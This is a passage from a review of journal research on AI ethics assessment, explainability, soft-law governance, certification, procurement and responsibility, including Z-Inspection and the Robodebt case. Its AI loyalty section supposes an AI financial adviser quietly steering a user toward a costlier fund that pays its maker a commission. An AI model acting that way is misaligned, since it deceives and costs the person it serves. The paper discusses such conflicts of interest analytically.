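In the last phase, **Resolve**, the team looks for ways to handle conflicts between values and makes recommendations. Vetter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dilemma. In a true dilemma, the system's owners can only choose a trade-off and be open about it. Better data or testing might ease a practical dilemma, and a third option avoids the conflict in a false one. The team made ten recommendations for BS-Net, including more varied training data, a panel of patients' representatives, an external audit, and a trial to compare the system alone, a radiologist alone, and the two together.

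The trial is the most important of these. It could show that radiologists give better scores with BS-Net than without it, but the doctors in the team noted that the amount of visible lung damage often does not change a patient's treatment. They therefore wanted a study of whether the system sped up work, improved decisions or led to better outcomes.

The team also thought an emergency might sometimes justify lower standards, if hospitals make such exceptions openly and record them. They argued that BS-Net should be compared with an exhausted radiologist on an overloaded ward, not a rested one. That comparison is reasonable during a surge, but the surge had passed by the time of the assessment. BS-Net had processed more than 19,000 images by mid-April 2021, and radiologists had handled only a fraction of them through its dedicated interface.

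### What the assessments changed

Allahabadi and colleagues describe no change that the hospital or the developers made in response to their findings. An earlier change to the workflow had caused one of the five problems. Radiologists at first saw the system's score only after making their own judgement, but they asked to see it sooner because that suited their routine. The developers were already studying whether radiologists simply confirmed the score. The assessment team left longer-term monitoring, which they call "ethical maintenance", to a second stage.

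Vetter and colleagues admit that getting a system's owners to act on recommendations is still an open problem. The team had more success with a skin cancer detection tool that was still being designed. Two experts gave conflicting but well-argued opinions on it, and the discussion led the developers to refine the tool's main goal. Early assessments are probably more likely to lead to changes, because developers have less to undo.

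Z-Inspection's developers wrote both the COVID-19 assessment and the review of lessons learned, and some of their claims are inconsistent. Vetter and colleagues describe all five of their assessments as self-assessments with the systems' owners, but later in the paper call them independent third-party assessments. Allahabadi and colleagues recommend the method partly because it can combine an audit of a system's code with audits of its functions and effects. Yet Vetter and colleagues say they could not carry out code reviews, security reviews or deliberate attacks on the systems, because they had no experts available to do so. The experts who work on the assessments are unpaid, and the systems' owners decide what information to give them.

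Patients also had little say. The COVID-19 team included patient representatives, but it lists the missing perspective of patients as a shortcoming, especially of those treated while the system was in use. The team also left legal questions out of the published assessment. A Z-Inspection report is best treated as a kind of peer review, a comparison Vetter and colleagues make. It can expose weak claims and overlooked risks, but it does not certify that a system is safe.

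Team size is another obstacle. After the COVID-19 trial, Vetter and colleagues recommended teams of 10 to 20 people, which is still a lot of expertise for one piece of software. The European Commission's Interoperable Europe web page, *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, lists the difficulty of assessing large numbers of systems and the influence of a team's composition on its findings as main challenges.

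The same page describes an assessment for the Dutch province of Friesland, which had developed a system to monitor nature reserves from satellite images. The technical group found that the system's maps were 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people. But it judged the system unready for use, partly because the training data were limited and checks on the ground happened only once every 12 years. The ecologists worried that the system relied on just two plant species. The ethics group added that the system's results could affect farmers if they led to stricter rules. The wider assessment was clearly useful here, because an accuracy test alone would have favoured the system.

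Other researchers have adopted or recommended Z-Inspection. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports its use in designing a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data, where it helped the people involved check their early decisions against the EU framework. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) includes it in a review of evaluation methods. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends such assessments to prepare for complying with the EU's AI Act, and says that Z-Inspection has improved systems' alignment with ethical principles and increased trust. The evidence it cites for those benefits is a 2022 paper by Zicari and colleagues, who invented the method. *Auditing of AI* (2024) notes that well-established standards for AI audits have yet to emerge, so there is no common standard for judging such claims.

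### Accuracy, explanation and trust

The EU guidelines count explicability among their four principles, and many researchers assume that people will trust a system more if they can understand its decisions. *Designing AI Using a Human-Centered Approach*, the editorial of the journal's March 2023 special issue, distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. A system is transparent if people can inspect its data and decisions, and explainable if they can understand why it reached a particular result. Trustworthiness is a separate property, since a film recommendation service can be reliably good even if its users don't know or care how it works.

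In the same special issue, Dragutin Petkovic argued that trustworthy AI needs both accuracy and explainability. He rejected the view, held by some researchers, that developers must give up accuracy to get explainability because the most accurate models are often the hardest to understand. He wanted developers to use explanations throughout the life of a high-stakes system, including when they test and maintain it. This is the strongest part of his case, because an explanation can reveal that a model reached the right answer for the wrong reason, an error that an accuracy figure can hide. For example, a classifier may rely on the source of a photograph instead of the face in it.

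BS-Net, for example, produces this kind of explanation by dividing an X-ray into small regions, blanking out one at a time, and recording how much the score changes. A map then highlights the regions that affected the score most. If these lay outside the lungs, a radiologist would have good reason to doubt the score. But the map is only an approximation. The technical group in the COVID-19 assessment warned that similar methods can produce very different explanations, and that the developers had not discussed the limitations of theirs.

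In a meta-analysis of 90 studies, which the journal published in March 2026, Atf and Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Explanations therefore seem to increase trust, but other factors matter too. A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because people can trust a system too much. The 2023 editorial quotes Hoffman and colleagues, who argue that a good explanation should also let users know when to mistrust a system. For a radiologist who sees BS-Net's score and map before forming an opinion, a convincing explanation of a wrong score could do more harm than no explanation.

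## What did its authors propose for governing AI and assigning responsibility?

The journal's main work on governance is its December 2021 special issue on soft law, meaning codes, standards, certification schemes and other rules that governments do not directly enforce. Its authors disagreed about how much such rules can achieve, and several suggested ways to enforce them, such as certificates and the terms of government contracts. The European Union has since passed a binding AI law, but postponed its rules for high-risk systems just before they were due to apply. Other papers discuss whose interests an AI system serves and who is to blame when it fails. Australia faced the question of blame after its government demanded at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from welfare recipients.

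### The soft law project and its database

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University edited the issue with Katina Michael. It grew out of a project the university ran with money from the Charles Koch Foundation. About 30 people from universities, companies and non-profits attended the first workshop in January 2020, according to the Center for Law, Science and Innovation's *Workshop on the Governance of AI through Soft Law*. Authors presented early drafts online that October. The journal published six of the resulting papers, and the *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* published others in a companion issue.

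Charles Koch, the industrialist behind the foundation, has long backed campaigns against government regulation, so it is fair to ask whether the project favoured voluntary rules from the start. In the issue's introduction, however, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) called soft law an "interim solution" that should not diminish the need for regulation, and one of the six papers was openly sceptical.

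The project also built a database of 634 soft law programs for AI, published between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were sets of principles, according to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's own account. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programs. Governments alone created 36% of the programs, Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, so soft law includes much more than industry self-regulation.

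Their most important finding is that only about 30% of the programs publicly mentioned any way to implement or enforce the rules. That figure is generous, since it counts measures as modest as staff training. The researchers relied mainly on English-language programs and used Google Translate for others, so the regional comparisons are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Can rules work without government enforcement?

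The United States had already governed the internet largely through soft law. In a workshop draft of his paper for the issue, Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, traces this approach to 1997, when the Clinton administration said the private sector should lead (Thierer, 2020). He argues that Barack Obama and Donald Trump both extended it to AI. For driverless cars, the Department of Transportation issued guidance that was numbered like software versions, reaching 4.0 in January 2020. Thierer thought these documents read more like friendly advice than restrictions. Also in January 2020, the Trump administration told agencies to avoid actions that would needlessly hamper AI and to consider voluntary frameworks.

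Thierer contrasted this with the EU, which was considering rules that could require companies to seek new approval after substantially changing a system. He doubted that such rules could keep up with constantly changing software, but he expected that the US might move closer to the European or Chinese model.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was the issue's main sceptic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law*, he argued that principles are no substitute for working out what AI changes and how the law should respond, and that they may delay that work. He wants lawmakers to look for the assumptions in existing law that AI breaks. Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* quotes him as saying that "there is no possible way to have some omnibus AI law".

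Marchant responds to such doubts by saying that regulation is slow even when officials want it. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he recalled a meeting with US federal agencies about nanotechnology. The agencies said they would have to rely mainly on soft law for a decade, because they could not write regulations until they had definitions and ways to measure things. This explains why soft law comes first, but it doesn't resolve Calo's worry that a government may feel less pressure to act once principles exist. Nor does the database show what lawmakers would have done without the 634 programs.

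Marchant admitted that many company principles had no follow-through. His paper for the issue proposed professional societies as bodies that could adopt AI rules and enforce them on their members. IEEE is such a society, and Marchant chaired one of its working groups on AI governance. But a society's power over its members depends on what they lose by leaving. Programmers can leave IEEE and keep the same job, unlike lawyers, who cannot practise if they lose their licence.

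In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (2021), Gutierrez examines enforcement across the whole database, starting from the premise that organisations need a reason to comply before any mechanism can work. In the Carnegie Council interview he named three reasons: fear that a government will turn its expectations into law, hope of avoiding a law, and self-interest, such as a better reputation or protection from lawsuits. The American video game industry, for example, created its own age ratings to keep Congress from imposing them. Two of the three reasons depend on a credible threat of legislation, which suggests that soft law will be weakest where legislators do not intend to act.

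### How certification is supposed to work

The self-interest argument is strongest if customers can tell which companies follow the rules. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains how a certificate could help them do so. It distinguishes two kinds of property that a buyer cannot easily see. "Credence attributes" become visible only after many observations, such as bias in a recruitment tool. "Potemkin attributes" are invisible from outside, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the tool before selling it.

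Suppose two companies sell recruitment software and only the first has paid for proper bias testing. Both advertise their product as fair. An employer can't tell which product was properly tested and buys the cheaper one, so the first company gains nothing from its testing. Now suppose an independent assessor inspects both companies' records, tests both products against published criteria, and certifies only the first. The employer can choose the certified product without understanding the tests. If enough employers do so, the second company has to improve or lose sales. Certification therefore improves companies' behaviour only if buyers care about the information it gives them.

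Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is wrong, for instance because the assessor relied on documents the company supplied. They recommend repeated assessments by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and real consequences for failing. In "means-ends decoupling", the company meets every criterion, but the criteria don't serve the program's purpose. A rule might require a particular dataset after better ones exist, or improve a system's accuracy while making it use much more energy.

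They rated four kinds of certification by drawing on research about other industries and on seven AI programs and proposals.

| Kind of certification | Feasibility | Certificate matches reality | Criteria serve the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer certifies its own system | High | Low | Medium |
| Third party certifies a system | Medium | High | Medium |
| Third party certifies a person | Medium | Low | Low |
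| Third party certifies an organisation | Medium | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the second row should be read cautiously. They rate how well a third-party certificate matches reality as "high" in their table but "medium" in their text, where they reason that assessment and enforcement can both fall short. They also had little experience to go on, since nobody had yet applied to the certification program for AI systems that Malta launched in 2020.

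Better evidence comes from studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. They found that certified companies are more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices perform better. Some of this correlation could arise because well-run companies are more willing to seek certification. Cihon and colleagues note that companies with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more seriously.

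Jonas Schuett, one of the four authors, summarized the paper for a wider audience in the *State of AI Ethics Report*. In that summary, *AI Certification*, Schuett (2022) presented the paper as an answer to how developers could be given reasons to adopt ethics principles.

### What governments can demand as buyers

A government that buys AI can ask for information directly instead of waiting for a certificate. In *Procurement as AI Governance*, Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) worried about agencies that cannot explain their own decisions because a contractor claims its software is a trade secret. They restated the argument in The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), using the example of a Texas school district that dismissed teachers partly because of scores from a private company's algorithm. The company refused to disclose its method. A federal court accepted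 the secrecy claim but let the teachers' case against the district go to trial because the teachers might have had no fair way to check their scores.

Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese proposed that agencies settle disclosure terms before signing a contract with a vendor. The contract could require the vendor to give up part of its trade secret protection, so that the agency can check for errors and the people affected can at least learn what data the algorithm uses and what results it produces. Ben Dor and Coglianese also hoped that large vendors would find it easier to apply the same standards to private customers. A contract has an advantage over most soft law because it legally binds the vendor even if no statute requires the clause.

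Agencies do not seem to have used this power much. The Federation of American Scientists examined thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. These are percentages of provisions, not contracts, and one well-written clause may be enough, but they are little evidence that agencies often negotiate over such matters. Some contracts run for a decade or more, so an omission can last that long.

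City governments often skip the negotiation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, staff buy cheap tools with purchasing cards, accept donated ones or use free services such as ChatGPT, and vendors add AI features to products that a city already has. In *AI regulation by contract*, procurement law specialist Albert Sanchez-Graells argues that UK public bodies lack the necessary digital skills and may have conflicts of interest, and that new legislation is needed. The Federation of American Scientists instead recommends improving contracts with standard clauses, partly because they don't require a new law. The two approaches are compatible, since a statute could make the clauses compulsory.

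The proposal still draws academic interest. *From Policy to Practice* (Cusenza, 2025) examines whether state contracts deliver what advocates of procurement expect. Coglianese was its discussant in December 2025.

### What happened after 2021

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and bears on almost every argument in the special issue. It is much closer to an omnibus AI law than Calo thought possible. It bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had powers over those models with no equivalent in any voluntary code. It can evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine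 providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

Marchant predicted in 2021 that the European system would contain a lot of soft law, and it does. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the rules for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, they can follow technical standards written by standards bodies.

The Act also departs from what Cihon and colleagues expected from the Commission's 2020 plans, which they had read as requiring independent certification for all high-risk systems. Under the final Act, developers can assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it. Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification low for accuracy but thought strong penalties could partly compensate. Much therefore depends on how often authorities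 check.

Nobody will be able to judge that for some time. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* by The National Law Review (July 2026). The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards were late. This supports Marchant's account of slow regulation, but it also weakens the idea of soft law as a quick stopgap, since here the voluntary standards held up the binding law.

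American policy has only partly matched Thierer's account. ORF America's *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence* describes how Congress asked for a voluntary risk management framework in 2021. But the agreement between presidents did not last. Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office because he considered it too regulatory, according to the Cato Institute.

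### AI that imitates empathy

Andrew McStay returned to soft law in the journal's September 2025 issue with *Emulated Empathy*, which examines whether a soft law standard can counter the risks of AI that imitates empathy. Such a system infers how someone feels and responds as if it understood. For example, an AI companion might detect loneliness in a user's messages and answer warmly. IEEE published an ethical standard for this technology in 2024, and McStay has worked on its guidance for AI companions.

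A standard is worth trying here because it can cover both companions that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and those that rely only on typed messages. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition includes only the first kind, so its specific rules on emotion recognition don't apply to the second. But a company that earns more from longer conversations has little reason to adopt a standard that discourages dependence, and users cannot easily tell whether the company complies. Without help from regulators, app stores or insurers, the standard would probably not change the products that cause most concern.

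### Whose interests does an AI adviser serve?

In September 2020, Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner published *AI Loyalty* in the journal. The paper is about the conflict between a company's income and its users' interests. People expect a doctor or lawyer to act in their interests, but an AI assistant may quietly favour the company that made it. Aguirre and colleagues call a system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts its users' interests first.

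Someone with $10,000 to invest might ask an AI adviser to choose between two similar funds. One charges 0.2% a year, and the other charges 1.2% and pays the adviser's maker a commission. If the adviser recommends the second fund, the user loses about $100 a year and may never find out why. Disclosing the commission would help, but a fully loyal adviser would recommend the cheaper fund.

Aguirre and colleagues wanted designers to consider loyalty alongside fairness and privacy, and they discussed encouraging it through means ranging from market competition to strong regulation. Competition alone seems unlikely to be enough, because disloyalty is a credence attribute in Cihon and colleagues' sense. One poor recommendation doesn't prove disloyalty, but an auditor who submits thousands of similar requests could detect a pattern. Loyalty also has limits as an ethical goal, since a perfectly loyal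 system might help its user cheat someone else. Aguirre and the same three co-authors later developed the idea into a governance framework in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

### Whom people blame, and who was responsible for Robodebt

In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (2024), Jordan Richard Schoenherr and Robert Thomson studied how outsiders assign responsibility. In two experiments, university students read scenarios about automated systems that failed. They rated the responsibility and trustworthiness of the operator, the developer and the AI, and indicated what kind of explanation they preferred. The responsibility ratings added up to more than 100%, and they did not rise and fall with the trustworthiness ratings. The type of technology and its apparent autonomy affected the judgements. Participants also preferred different kinds of explanation for successes and failures.

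Schoenherr and Thomson took the totals above 100% as a sign that people were not being wholly rational, and suggested that trust in an AI may stand in for trust in its developer. The first conclusion is debatable, because an operator who ignores a warning and a developer who knew the warning was badly designed can each be fully responsible for the same accident, and courts often hold several parties liable for all of the damage. The results show that people will assign some blame to software, even though it cannot pay compensation. But students judging short scenarios may reason differently from investigators or victims.

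Robodebt, the subject of a 2024 editorial by Katina Michael in the journal, shows what the three categories leave out. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to look for welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging assigned them A$1,000 for every fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$13,000. The government then expected recipients to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

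In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt's calculation was simple arithmetic and worked as designed, although the editorial's title places the scheme under "algorithmic bias". The fault was using an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A better algorithm audit might have exposed this, and so would legal advice if officials had sought and heeded it. The Royal Commission concentrated on the ministers and senior public servants who had designed, approved and defended the scheme, a group that does not fit easily into "operator", "developer" or "AI".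 In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.
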